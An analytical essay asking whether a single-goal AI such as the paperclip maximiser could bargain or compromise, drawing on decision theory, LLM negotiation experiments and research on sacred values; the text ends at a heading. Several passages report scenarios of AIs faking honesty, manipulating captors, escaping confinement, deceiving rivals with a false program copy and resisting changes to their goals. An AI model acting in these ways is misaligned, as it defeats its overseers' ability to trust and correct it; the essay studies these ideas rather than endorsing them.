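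Some decision theories recommend that an agent keep its promise even after collecting the reward, if the other side gave the reward only because it correctly predicted that the agent would do so. The pessimists accept this but argue that it doesn't help captors who can't make such a prediction. A machine has a reason to make its honesty easy to check, but a stronger reason to fake honesty. The pessimists expect a very capable machine to manipulate its captors or break out rather than make a deal. They also argue that anyone who understood a machine well enough to trust its promise could probably build one with good values instead.

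On this argument, a paperclip maximiser would keep the bargain if its release really depended on doing so. The claim about building a good machine instead seems less certain, because it might be easier to check whether a machine will keep one narrow promise than to build a machine with good values, especially if people can watch it keep the promise step by step. But a promise to hand over half the universe, after the machine has become far more capable than its captors, is not a narrow promise that people can check in this way.

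### Ways to make a deal hold

Salib and Goldstein hope that repeated trade would keep the peace. It discourages cheating more strongly when each exchange is small. If the paperclip and staple maximisers exchange ten units at a time, one that cheats gains at most ten units and loses all later trade.

AIs might also let each other inspect their programs, which humans can't do with their minds. But an AI could send its rival a copy of an honest program while running a different one. Researchers would need tools to check both what a program will do and whether it is the one in control.

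The two AIs could avoid this problem by together building a third AI whose only purpose would be to carry out the agreement. Each would watch the construction from the start. They would then take turns handing over their resources to it in small amounts, so that neither could gain much by stopping early. The new AI could also check each side's secrets without passing them on, which would help with the problem of private information.

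They would have to choose its goal carefully. If the goal weighted paperclips at 65% and staples at 35%, and each unit of steel made one unit of either, it would get the highest score by turning all the steel into paperclips. To get the agreed split, they would need to tell it to make 585 units of steel into paperclips and 315 into staples. The plan also requires each builder to understand the design well enough to notice sabotage, which would be hard for humans working with a much more capable AI.

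Other researchers have looked for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one of these on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob could have an AI negotiate for him and give it a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. The AI would care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements.

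Alice could then threaten to burn her money instead. The threat would cost her the same to carry out and would be just as likely to work, but if Bob's AI refused and she burned the money, Bob would lose nothing. This protects Bob only if Alice believes the AI really cares about the burned money.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a matching threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. They wanted the models to give in to the first two equally often and to ignore the third. They tried four methods on models that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

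- A prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Further training taught GPT-3.5 to respond to threats of burning money as it would to ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure had the model detect a threat to burn money, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation without seeing the original.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model with extra training in translation.

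Further training made the two kinds of response match most closely. The three-step procedure did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. It changed the models' choices by about 1–5% in 1,216 other scenarios, where a model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Further training changed those choices by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10% when they didn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more questions.

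These tests show that researchers can make a language model treat two kinds of threat almost alike. No opponent took part, so the tests don't establish whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real negotiator could also make counteroffers or call the police.

### A bargaining experiment

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how humans, language models and specially written programs trade when nobody knows what the goods are worth to the others. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for each of the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

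The players took turns proposing trades, three each. The other two could accept or decline, and if both accepted, the computer picked one at random to trade with the proposer. The study recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games in total and could keep their gains from one game as a bonus. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after each response.

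The table shows how much each type of group gained, as a share of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off.

| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

Humans and GPT-4o gained similar amounts but traded differently. Humans tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o was more generous, and in the trades that other copies of it accepted, it gave about 1.7 chips for each chip it requested. The Bayesian agents asked for much more. In the three-colour game, a successful proposal earned its proposer an average of $3.17 among Bayesian agents, $1.21 among humans and $0.44 for GPT-4o.

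The Bayesian agents bargained hard and often had their proposals rejected, but they still gained the most from trade. Each accepted any offer that would give it an immediate gain and that it had enough chips to make. When one of them refused a trade it had the chips for, it would have gained nothing from it, usually because the proposer had guessed its values wrongly. The others could learn something about its values from the refusal and use this in their next proposals.

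Even so, they never reached the maximum. Qian and colleagues note that when players bargain with private information, no method can guarantee both that they will make every worthwhile trade and that they will have no reason to misrepresent their values.

The experiment can't show how advanced AIs would bargain with humans. Each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so nobody tested how people who expect fair offers would respond to the Bayesian agents' demands. The computer carried out every accepted trade immediately, so players couldn't break a promise, and they couldn't take each other's chips by force either. Both language models date from 2024 and had fairly simple instructions. The researchers wrote the Bayesian program specifically for this game, and they saw no reason to think its methods would work in negotiations that depend on trust.

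## What it takes to refuse a trade on principle

The paperclip maximisers in earlier examples refused deals because they could win without one, doubted the other side's promises, or hoped for a better offer. They would have accepted if the odds or payoffs had been different enough. An agent that refuses on principle turns down a deal even though it knows the deal would bring more of what it is trying to get.

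### The one-staple test

Suppose a staple maximiser offers a paperclip-making agent enough steel for 1,000 paperclips in return for making one staple, which takes as much steel as one paperclip. The staple has no other effects. If the steel is certain to arrive, the agent gains 999 paperclips. If there is only a 10% chance, the agent still gains an expected 0.1 × 1,000 − 1 = 99 paperclips.

A paperclip maximiser accepts. It has nothing against staples, and this one costs it only a little steel.

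Another agent might dislike staples for their own sake but rank paperclips first. Economists and philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This agent wouldn't make a staple if it gained no paperclips by doing so. But the deal brings more paperclips, so its dislike of staples doesn't affect its choice, and it accepts too.

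Uncertainty makes the second goal matter even less. Suppose the agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that yields a paperclip with probability one in a billion and a staple otherwise. The gamble yields a billionth of a paperclip in expectation and doing nothing yields none, so the agent gambles, although it will almost certainly end up with a staple. It would refuse only if the chance of a paperclip were exactly zero.

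This breaks continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If you prefer A to B and B to C, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C that you find exactly as good as B, and here there isn't one. An ordinary utility function therefore can't describe the agent. In practice, though, two plans will hardly ever tie in expected paperclips, so the agent will behave almost exactly like a paperclip maximiser.

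Reversing the order of the two goals makes the agent refuse the trade. It now wants as few staples in the world as possible and cares about paperclips only as a tie-breaker, so it turns down the 999 paperclips. But it would still make a staple if that led its rival to make a hundred fewer staples.

An agent with a side constraint would refuse even then. The philosopher Robert Nozick used this term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to mean a limit on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted respecting people's rights with minimising total violations, which could require violating one person's rights to prevent several worse violations by others. Similarly, a rule against making staples applies to the agent's own acts and doesn't require it to reduce the number of staples in the world.

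The table compares four agents. In the second deal, the number of paperclips stays the same.

| What the agent wants | Make one staple and gain 999 paperclips | Make one staple so that a rival makes 100 fewer | Let a rival make 100 more staples and gain 999 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | Accepts | Indifferent | Accepts |
| Paperclips first, fewer staples second | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
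| Fewer staples first, paperclips second | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Paperclips, with a rule against making staples | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

The agent in the last row can still compromise on many things. It could agree to take 585 of the 900 disputed units of steel and let the staple maximiser have the rest, since it wouldn't have to make any staples itself.

An agent that rejects an offer of 999 paperclips on principle fails to maximise paperclips, because it knows that accepting would yield more than refusing. Refusing as a bargaining tactic is different, because the agent expects the refusal to bring it more paperclips in the end.

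A maximiser might also follow a strict rule because it doesn't trust its own judgement. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) describe an argument of this kind that utilitarian philosophers have made since Mill. It holds that most political terrorists think they are acting for the greater good, but in hindsight essentially all of them were wrong, so a person might do better never to commit terrorism, even when it seems justified. A paperclip maximiser that kept falling for bad offers from staple makers could adopt a rule against staples for the same reason. But it would break the rule whenever it knew that doing so would yield more paperclips, and in the one-staple test it does know this, by stipulation.

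### What a paperclip maximiser won't take as payment

People who think a paperclip maximiser can't compromise are right about one thing. Someone who likes both tea and coffee will give up some tea for enough coffee. A paperclip maximiser has no such exchange rate between paperclips and staples as ends. If someone offers it a trillion staples for one paperclip, and it can't use the staples for anything, it will refuse. (If it can melt them down, it will accept at once.)

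A paperclip maximiser's attitude to paperclips looks like that of people who say no amount of money could make up for the loss of a species. Baron and Leshner call such commitments protected values, and describe them in economic terms as an infinite rate of exchange between one good and another. By that definition, the maximiser protects paperclips against anything else it might value for its own sake.

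A paperclip maximiser doesn't protect any particular paperclip. It would melt down a hundred of them to repair a machine that makes ten thousand. It would also sell them if the money would buy enough wire to make more. Its single goal means it will only accept things that lead to more paperclips, but doesn't by itself make it demand more in return.

A maximiser accepts only trades that further its goal, and this sometimes prevents a deal. If the other side can offer only gratitude, or a painting that nobody will buy, the maximiser gains nothing by agreeing. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would also have nothing to exchange if they had used up their raw materials and held only finished paperclips and staples that neither could recycle.

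An agent with many goals is easier to compensate in a trade, because it values more of what others can offer. It may also have more reasons to refuse, as people often do.

### Things people won't sell

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not weigh it against ordinary goods. They call it a taboo trade-off when people exchange something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money, and a tragic trade-off when people have to choose between two sacred things, such as one life and another.

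In the first experiment, 127 students from political groups at a university judged routine purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, their moral outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all objected to the taboo purchases, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded them.

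In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or use the money for equipment and salaries. Some read that Robert found the decision easy, and others that he thought about it for a long time. The table shows how outraged they were.

| Robert's decision | Decides quickly | Decides after long thought |
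|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money for other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |

When Robert had to choose between Johnny's life and money, thinking for a long time increased people's outrage at him, even if he went on to save the boy. When the choice was between Johnny and another sick child, long thought reduced average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Tetlock and colleagues argue that people see comparing a life with money as a betrayal in itself. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to avoid comparing paperclips with other things, because it loses nothing by working out what an offer is worth.

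These experiments measured how people judged other people's trades. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) instead asked Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about peace deals that would affect their own lives. Everyone in their experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but some, whom the researchers called moral absolutists, also said that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving way.

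Each person read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. One was a basic two-state agreement with a painful concession, another added a material benefit, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group took part in two such experiments, and the table gives one example from each.

| Group | Absolutists | Concession | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
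|---|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | 46% | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| 719 students | 54% | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| 535 refugees | More than 80% | Palestinians give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

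The symbolic concessions were meant to add nothing practical. For instance, under the settlers' basic deal Israel would already take in no refugees, so a Palestinian promise to drop the claim changed nothing in practice.

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but increased both among the absolutists. Symbolic concessions made absolutists less angry in all three groups. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among students, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers to a quarter, although the effect on the settlers' average support for violence was statistically borderline.

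Someone who turns down money for land may still be a maximiser. A settler who cared only about how much land Israel held would reject money that couldn't buy more land. But such a settler would have no reason to be angrier about giving up the West Bank for $1 billion a year than for nothing, since the money would at worst be useless. The settler would also gain nothing if the other side renounced a claim that the deal had already defeated.

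A maximiser might react in these ways if it learned something new from the offers. It could take the money as a sign of a trick, or the symbolic concession as a sign that the other side would keep its word. The second explanation doesn't fit well with the findings of Ginges and colleagues, since symbolic concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

Tomasik finds some hope in this kind of research. If people will give up one sacred value in return for a concession on another, then compromise with them is possible, but it requires more than one kind of thing to trade.

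### How firm are these refusals?

The surveys by Ginges and colleagues have limits. The deals were hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down real money. Most of the statistical tests were one-tailed, meaning they covered only effects in the predicted direction, which made such effects easier to find.

*Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (Dehghani, Atran and colleagues, 2010) tested the idea in another dispute. Three of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this wasn't an independent replication. The researchers asked 1,418 Iranians, recruited online, about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some versions added $40 billion for Iran or a threat of further sanctions if Iran refused.

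About 14% of participants said that Iran should never give up nuclear energy, however great the benefits. Among them, adding money or threats to the deal lowered approval and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. This held when the researchers allowed for suspicion that the deal was meant to mislead. The additions made no difference to the other participants, whereas the non-absolutists among the settlers and students had become less opposed when offered more.

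A second experiment asked 579 people about nuclear weapons, and there the additions didn't backfire. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that nuclear energy had become sacred in a way that weapons had not. They may be right, but only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the issue sacred, compared with 193 in the other, so it may have missed an effect. When the researchers compared the two experiments directly, the difference in the backfire effect fell just short of statistical significance for anger and was far from significant for approval.

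In *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012), people could earn real money by disowning their values. The 43 participants chose between 62 pairs of opposing statements, on subjects ranging from whether they preferred Coke or Pepsi to whether they would kill an innocent person. For each choice, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement, or refuse to sell. They then rolled dice for each choice they had put up for sale. If the number was higher than their price, they received that many dollars and had to sign a document that included the opposite statement.

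On average, participants put 59% of their choices up for sale. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal. If those who refused had just wanted a bit more than $100, one would expect more prices of $80 or $90. When asked again 6 to 14 months later about the values they had refused to sell, participants gave the same answer 96% of the time. In brain scans of 32 participants, these values were associated with more activity in areas that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules.

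However, signing a statement that you would kill someone isn't the same as killing anyone, and the money was less than it looked. Berns and colleagues paid each person the average across all 62 items, sold and unsold, so selling one more value for $100 would have raised the payment by only about $1.60. The refusals show that people wouldn't sign away some beliefs for a small sum, but leave open whether they would for a large one.

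Baron and Leshner tested such commitments by asking 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or using baby rabbits to test cosmetics. In 57% of their answers, the students said the act was unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to think of a benefit that might justify the act, they could about half the time. Even then they usually kept their original answer, and they changed only about 10% of the absolute refusals.

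Low probabilities had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people imagined deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. Some said they would accept it only if it caused no harm, or would reject it even then. Yet with a guaranteed benefit and a one-in-ten-million chance of harm, they approved the wheat in 43% of cases, compared with 7.5% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

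Protected values also resemble side constraints in some ways. Baron and Leshner report earlier findings that people with such a value for forests are less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. These people also think it wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect no forest. Like the agent with a rule against making staples, they object to doing the act themselves.

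Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone describes it as routine or tragic. For example, a government that puts a price on a life may meet less resistance if it describes the choice as one between some lives and others.

The evidence suggests that some people do refuse on principle, at least in what they say, and that adding money to the offer can make them refuse more firmly. But many apparently absolute refusals weaken when the harm is unlikely or the trade is described differently.

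### Rejecting free money

The ultimatum game is a simpler test, and people play it for real money. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. When strangers play once and anonymously, a second player who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced the game in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982). They had 21 pairs of students in Cologne divide sums of 4 to 10 German marks. The most common offer was half, and the average was a little over a third. The second players rejected two offers in the first session. When the students played again a week later, offers were lower, and the second players rejected about a quarter of them.

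Many later experiments had similar results. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 of them in 2004 and found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the total and that the other players rejected about 16% of offers. Players often reject offers below 20%.

These rejections also show people turning down a known gain, but they are not universal. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the average offer was only 26%, yet people rejected only one of 21 offers. Rejections also seem to become rarer when the stakes are very high. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in villages in north-east India, with stakes of up to about 1,600 hours' pay. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 people rejected an offer, although many of the offers were low.

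Chimpanzees behave more like pure maximisers than humans do. When Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) had chimpanzees play a version of the ultimatum game for raisins, the animals accepted most offers above zero, however unequal.

People who reject low offers may care about fairness as well as money. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed a utility function in which a player loses utility for each dollar the other player is ahead. If the responder accepts $2 out of $10, the proposer ends up $6 ahead. If the responder loses half a unit of utility for each of those $6, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects the offer. On this account, the responder is still maximising utility, but that utility depends on the other player's payoff as well as their own.

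In an ultimatum game, Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) limited proposers to two options, one of which was always to keep 8 points and offer 2. 44% of responders rejected this offer when the alternative was an equal split, but only 9% did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. A utility function that depends only on how many points each player gets can't explain the difference, because the offer was the same in both cases. It would also have to take into account what the proposer could have done instead.

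### Isn't the refuser maximising something too?

If one can add fairness to the utility function, and then the proposer's other options, one could presumably keep adding things until the function fitted any behaviour. This suggests an objection to the one-staple test, on which maximisers accept the deal and only non-maximisers refuse. An agent that refuses to make a staple may also be maximising a utility function, one that gives a high score to refusing.

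The objection is correct, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that it applies to any agent. Suppose we know what an agent would do in every situation. We can define a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does exactly that and 0 points whenever it does anything else, so the agent always gets the highest possible score. Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always chooses the action beginning with the letter A.

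Shah argued against the idea that a highly intelligent AI must pursue goals dangerously because it will look like an expected utility maximiser. Anything can look like one, so nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from that label alone. To predict whether an agent will compromise, one has to know what it maximises.

A function that makes an agent refuse the one-staple deal has to depend on something besides the number of paperclips, such as whether the agent has made a staple. For example, the function could count the paperclips and subtract a trillion if the agent ever makes a staple. Such an agent would refuse the deal for 999 paperclips but accept it for two trillion, so it refuses because the offer is too small, not on principle.

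An agent whose utility function has a ceiling comes closer to refusing a trade on principle. Suppose its utility from paperclips rises towards 1 but never reaches it, and making a staple lowers its utility by 2. No number of paperclips can then outweigh the certainty of making a staple. But a one-in-ten-million risk of making one lowers expected utility by only 0.0000002, which even a modest number of paperclips could outweigh.

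This agent behaves rather like the people who would never accept a harm that was certain but approved the wheat when harm was very unlikely. Baron and Leshner consider that pattern inconsistent unless the benefit has a maximum value. In that case, a person could consistently refuse to do something, whatever the reward, and still accept a small risk of doing it.

An agent like this can perfectly maximise a fixed goal and still turn down 999 paperclips on principle. It does so because its goal includes not making staples, which is not part of the usual paperclip maximiser's goal.

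Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that an observer can make any behaviour look consistent, but argues that an agent's actual preferences matter too. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

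The same distinction applies to two agents that both refuse to make a staple. One has a rule against it and no wish to change. The other cares only about paperclips and refuses because of a leftover habit or a mistake in its reasoning. An observer who saw only their refusals couldn't tell them apart. But the second agent ends up with fewer paperclips than it could have, so if it notices this and can change its behaviour, it has a reason to start accepting the trades. Grace thinks such pressures tend to make agents pursue their goals more consistently, though she doesn't claim to know how strong the pressures are.

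## Where the idea of the rigid maximiser comes from

People who think a paperclip maximiser could never compromise rarely say where they got the idea. They may have read the writings that made the example famous, and psychologists have studied some related attitudes. But no one seems to have run an experiment asking people whether an agent with a single goal would accept a deal, so any account of how people reach this view is partly conjecture.

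The idea probably doesn't come from a general belief that machines won't cooperate. In *Algorithm Exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play economic games with either a human or an AI. The players expected the AI to be about as cooperative as a human, but took advantage of it more. However, the researchers didn't present the AI as pursuing only one goal, and doing so might have changed what the players expected.

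### A story with no opponents

Accounts of the example's origin differ. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) credits Bostrom with the first description. A later version, Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits Yudkowsky, who mentioned the idea on a mailing list for extropians, enthusiasts for radical technological progress.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) illustrates how arbitrary a machine's goal could be by imagining a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist "any attempt to alter this goal". Later, he describes well-meaning programmers who build such a machine by mistake, which then turns the Earth and growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

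Between these two passages, Bostrom explains why the first superintelligence might have no rivals. It could plan better than anyone else and might develop weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. It could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere. Even if its makers confined it to a computer with only a text connection, it might talk them into letting it out. He also thinks the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take only days.

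Bostrom doesn't discuss bargaining, and the machine in his story would have little use for it. The fact that it makes no concessions doesn't show that its goal rules out compromise, because the story also gives it overwhelming power. Similarly, a landlord who won't lower the rent when he has twenty applicants for every flat might lower it when he has fewer.

Other versions make the same assumption. In the Alignment Forum entry, the machine improves its own intelligence until it is far beyond human level. The entry says a less intelligent AI might also take over an automated society with some narrow trick. Its conclusion is about a machine with "full power over the lightcone", meaning everything the machine could ever reach or affect. In *Let's make paperclips!*, a retelling by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, the AI transforms everything within its reach. The agents that learn to cooperate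 and form lasting partnerships in his version are the machines that populate the world afterwards.

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* defines a paperclip maximiser only by how it chooses, so a machine could fit the definition and have almost no power.

The paperclip maximiser was meant to show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee humane values, not to teach anything about negotiation. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI whose internal development leaves it with a goal nobody gave it, though many readers thought the lesson was that people might give an AI the wrong instructions. The newer name, "squiggle maximiser", refers to tiny molecular shapes that such an AI might happen to value, and is less likely to make people think of a paperclip factory.

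One popular version of the story does include the period before the machine wins. In Frank Lantz's computer game *Universal Paperclips* (2017), the player is a paperclip-maximising AI that trades with humans for quite a while, selling paperclips to buy wire. It also earns its makers' trust with gifts such as a cure for cancer, and takes over only once it has the means.

### Two billion lives against two paperclips

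Yudkowsky himself wrote about a paperclip maximiser that hadn't defeated humanity. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. A paperclip maximiser from another universe can use the same substance to make paperclips. Each side can cooperate or try to seize more of the substance, but seizing it destroys some.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser seizes more |
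|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives saved, 2 paperclips | No lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans seize more** | 3 billion lives saved, no paperclips | 1 billion lives saved, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by seizing more, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. Salib and Goldstein describe a similar dilemma between people and AIs.

Yudkowsky chose these numbers to make readers indignant. In the usual version of the dilemma, two prisoners decide whether to testify against each other, and students must pretend not to care what happens to the other prisoner. Yudkowsky thought few people could do this, because they have a sense of fairness and some sympathy for a stranger. Hardly anyone minds if a machine that feels no pain loses two paperclips, so in his version readers feel what it is like to want to betray the other player.

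In this game, the paperclip maximiser, like the humans, would rather both sides cooperated than both seized more. It would sign an agreement to cooperate if an outsider could enforce it, because it gets two paperclips if both sides cooperate and only one if both seize more.

Without an outsider, it might still cooperate if the humans could predict its choice. Suppose they copy whatever they predict it will do, and they predict correctly with probability r. Cooperating then gives it an expected 2r paperclips, and seizing more gives it r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r. It should cooperate if r is greater than 3/4.

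Yudkowsky made this kind of arrangement hard. The two sides have not met before and will not meet again. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans can't offer to make paperclips for it or threaten to destroy them. One reader asked how the two sides could bind themselves to cooperate, and another replied that the conditions were probably meant to prevent that. A third concluded that humans had to defect, meaning seize more. Yudkowsky pointed out in the comments that he hadn't said he would defect.

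The story may also have encouraged readers to see the maximiser as an enemy. *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cites it as an example of how Yudkowsky discourages sympathy for "Clippy", a common nickname for the paperclip maximiser. A reader who remembers the indignation could easily forget that both players wanted a deal.

### From a fixed goal to a fixed plan

Much of the theory behind the example comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all advanced AIs would protect their utility functions from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. It would then work against everything it used to care about. An agent that foresaw this would resist the change, as Gandhi does when he refuses the pill.

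A goal that resists change does not require a plan that resists change, though it is easy to assume that it does. A thermostat holds a room at 20°C by turning the heating on and off, and would fail if it always did the same thing. Similarly, if the paperclip maximiser's chance of winning a fight over the 900 units of steel fell from 2/3 to 1/3, the smallest share it would accept would fall from 540 units to 270, while its goal stayed the same.

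The AIs Omohundro describes are very flexible about their methods. If programmers deny an AI access to its own code, he expects it to look for a way around the barrier. If they make it feel sick at the thought of altering itself, it might build other agents to run the altered code instead. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he describes a chess robot that wants money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Hiring a tutor is a trade, and the robot wants to make it because it cares so much about chess.

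He also allows for cases in which an AI would change its utility function. In two obscure cases, the function refers to its own stored value, or takes up so much memory that the AI would do better to delete parts of it. In a more interesting case, which he attributes to Carl Shulman, an AI in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and let its opponents see the change.

Suppose the staple maximiser is thinking of stealing 20 units of steel, and punishing the theft would use up 50 units of the paperclip maximiser's steel. If the two will never deal with each other again, a plain paperclip maximiser wouldn't punish the thief, because it would only lose more steel, and the thief knows this. If the paperclip maximiser makes itself want revenge badly enough, and can prove it, the thief will leave the steel alone. But the paperclip maximiser has then changed its goal,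 and would accept any reasonable loss of paperclips to punish a theft.

Shulman also questioned how dangerous these drives would be in an AI that might defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of winning. According to a summary of his report, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), a lower chance of success gives the AI less reason to fight rather than cooperate.

Some retellings make the confusion easier. Bostrom's machine resists attempts to "alter" its goal, but in an Innovation Toronto article, *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control*, it resists attempts to "divert" it from the goal. An offer of steel in exchange for making a few staples sounds like a diversion from making paperclips, but it doesn't alter the goal and may well serve it. This wording may have misled some readers, but that is conjecture.

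### Zealots and obsessives

People naturally imagine an agent with one goal as a fanatic. Omohundro says in his talk that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The comparison is good in some respects, since the robot would have no conscience and would hurt people to get what it needed.

Fanatics also give a fair idea of what one dominant aim can do to a person. In *On the Psychology of Extremism*, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2021) argue that people normally restrain themselves because they have several needs to satisfy, and that when one need dominates the others, people become willing to do things they would otherwise avoid.

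Someone willing to do almost anything for a goal will also make deals that serve it. Captain Ahab in Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851) wants to kill the white whale that took his leg. He lets his crew go on catching ordinary whales, partly because he fears they would turn against him, and so endanger the hunt, if he took away their hope of being paid. But when a captain whose son is lost at sea offers to pay him for two days of searching, Ahab refuses, because the search would delay the hunt and he has no use for the money.

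Real obsessives are often less consistent than the rigid maximiser. In 1975, the chess champion Bobby Fischer was due to defend his title against Anatoly Karpov. He wanted an unlimited match, won by the first player to win ten games, and the international chess federation agreed. It refused his demand to keep the title if they reached nine wins each. Fischer gave up the title and played no competitive chess in public until 1992.

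An agent that wanted only to play as much high-level chess as possible would have accepted the federation's terms. Fischer refused them, presumably because he also cared about other things, such as getting the conditions he thought a champion deserved. People who treat a value as sacred may refuse an offer because taking it would feel like a betrayal, and a zealot may hate the other side or fear what his comrades would say. A paperclip maximiser has none of these motives unless they help it make paperclips. Anyone who models it on a human fanatic is likely to attribute them to it without noticing.

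### The Terminator and the broom

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), an AI called Skynet sends a robot back in time to kill Sarah Connor. Kyle Reese, who has come to protect her, warns her: "It can't be bargained with. It can't be reasoned with." Reese treats two separate claims as one. No moral argument will sway a paperclip maximiser, but it may well accept an offer.

Reese is right that Sarah can't bargain with the robot. Its goal is her death, so it has no use for any agreement that leaves her alive, just as no deal benefits both a paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser. But a stranger who knew Sarah's address could trade that information with the robot. It is a mistake to treat a machine whose only goal is to kill you as a model for every machine with a single goal.

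Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, assures readers early on that researchers who worry about advanced AI aren't worried about Skynet, so she evidently expected people to have the film in mind. Her remark doesn't show that the film taught them what to expect from negotiating with a machine, although they could easily have learned it from Reese's warning.

Conn reports that Yudkowsky said at a conference in New York that a runaway AI would probably be less like the Terminator than like the broom in Disney's *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse brings the broom to life to carry water for him, and it keeps going after the room has flooded. When he chops it up, the pieces turn into more brooms and continue carrying water.

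The broom is a better picture of an AI that does harm without malice, but it is a poor picture of a maximiser because it only repeats one action. If it wanted as much water in the room as possible, it would drop its buckets as soon as Mickey offered it a fire hose, and he might get it to leave one corner dry in exchange.

### People who never settle for second best

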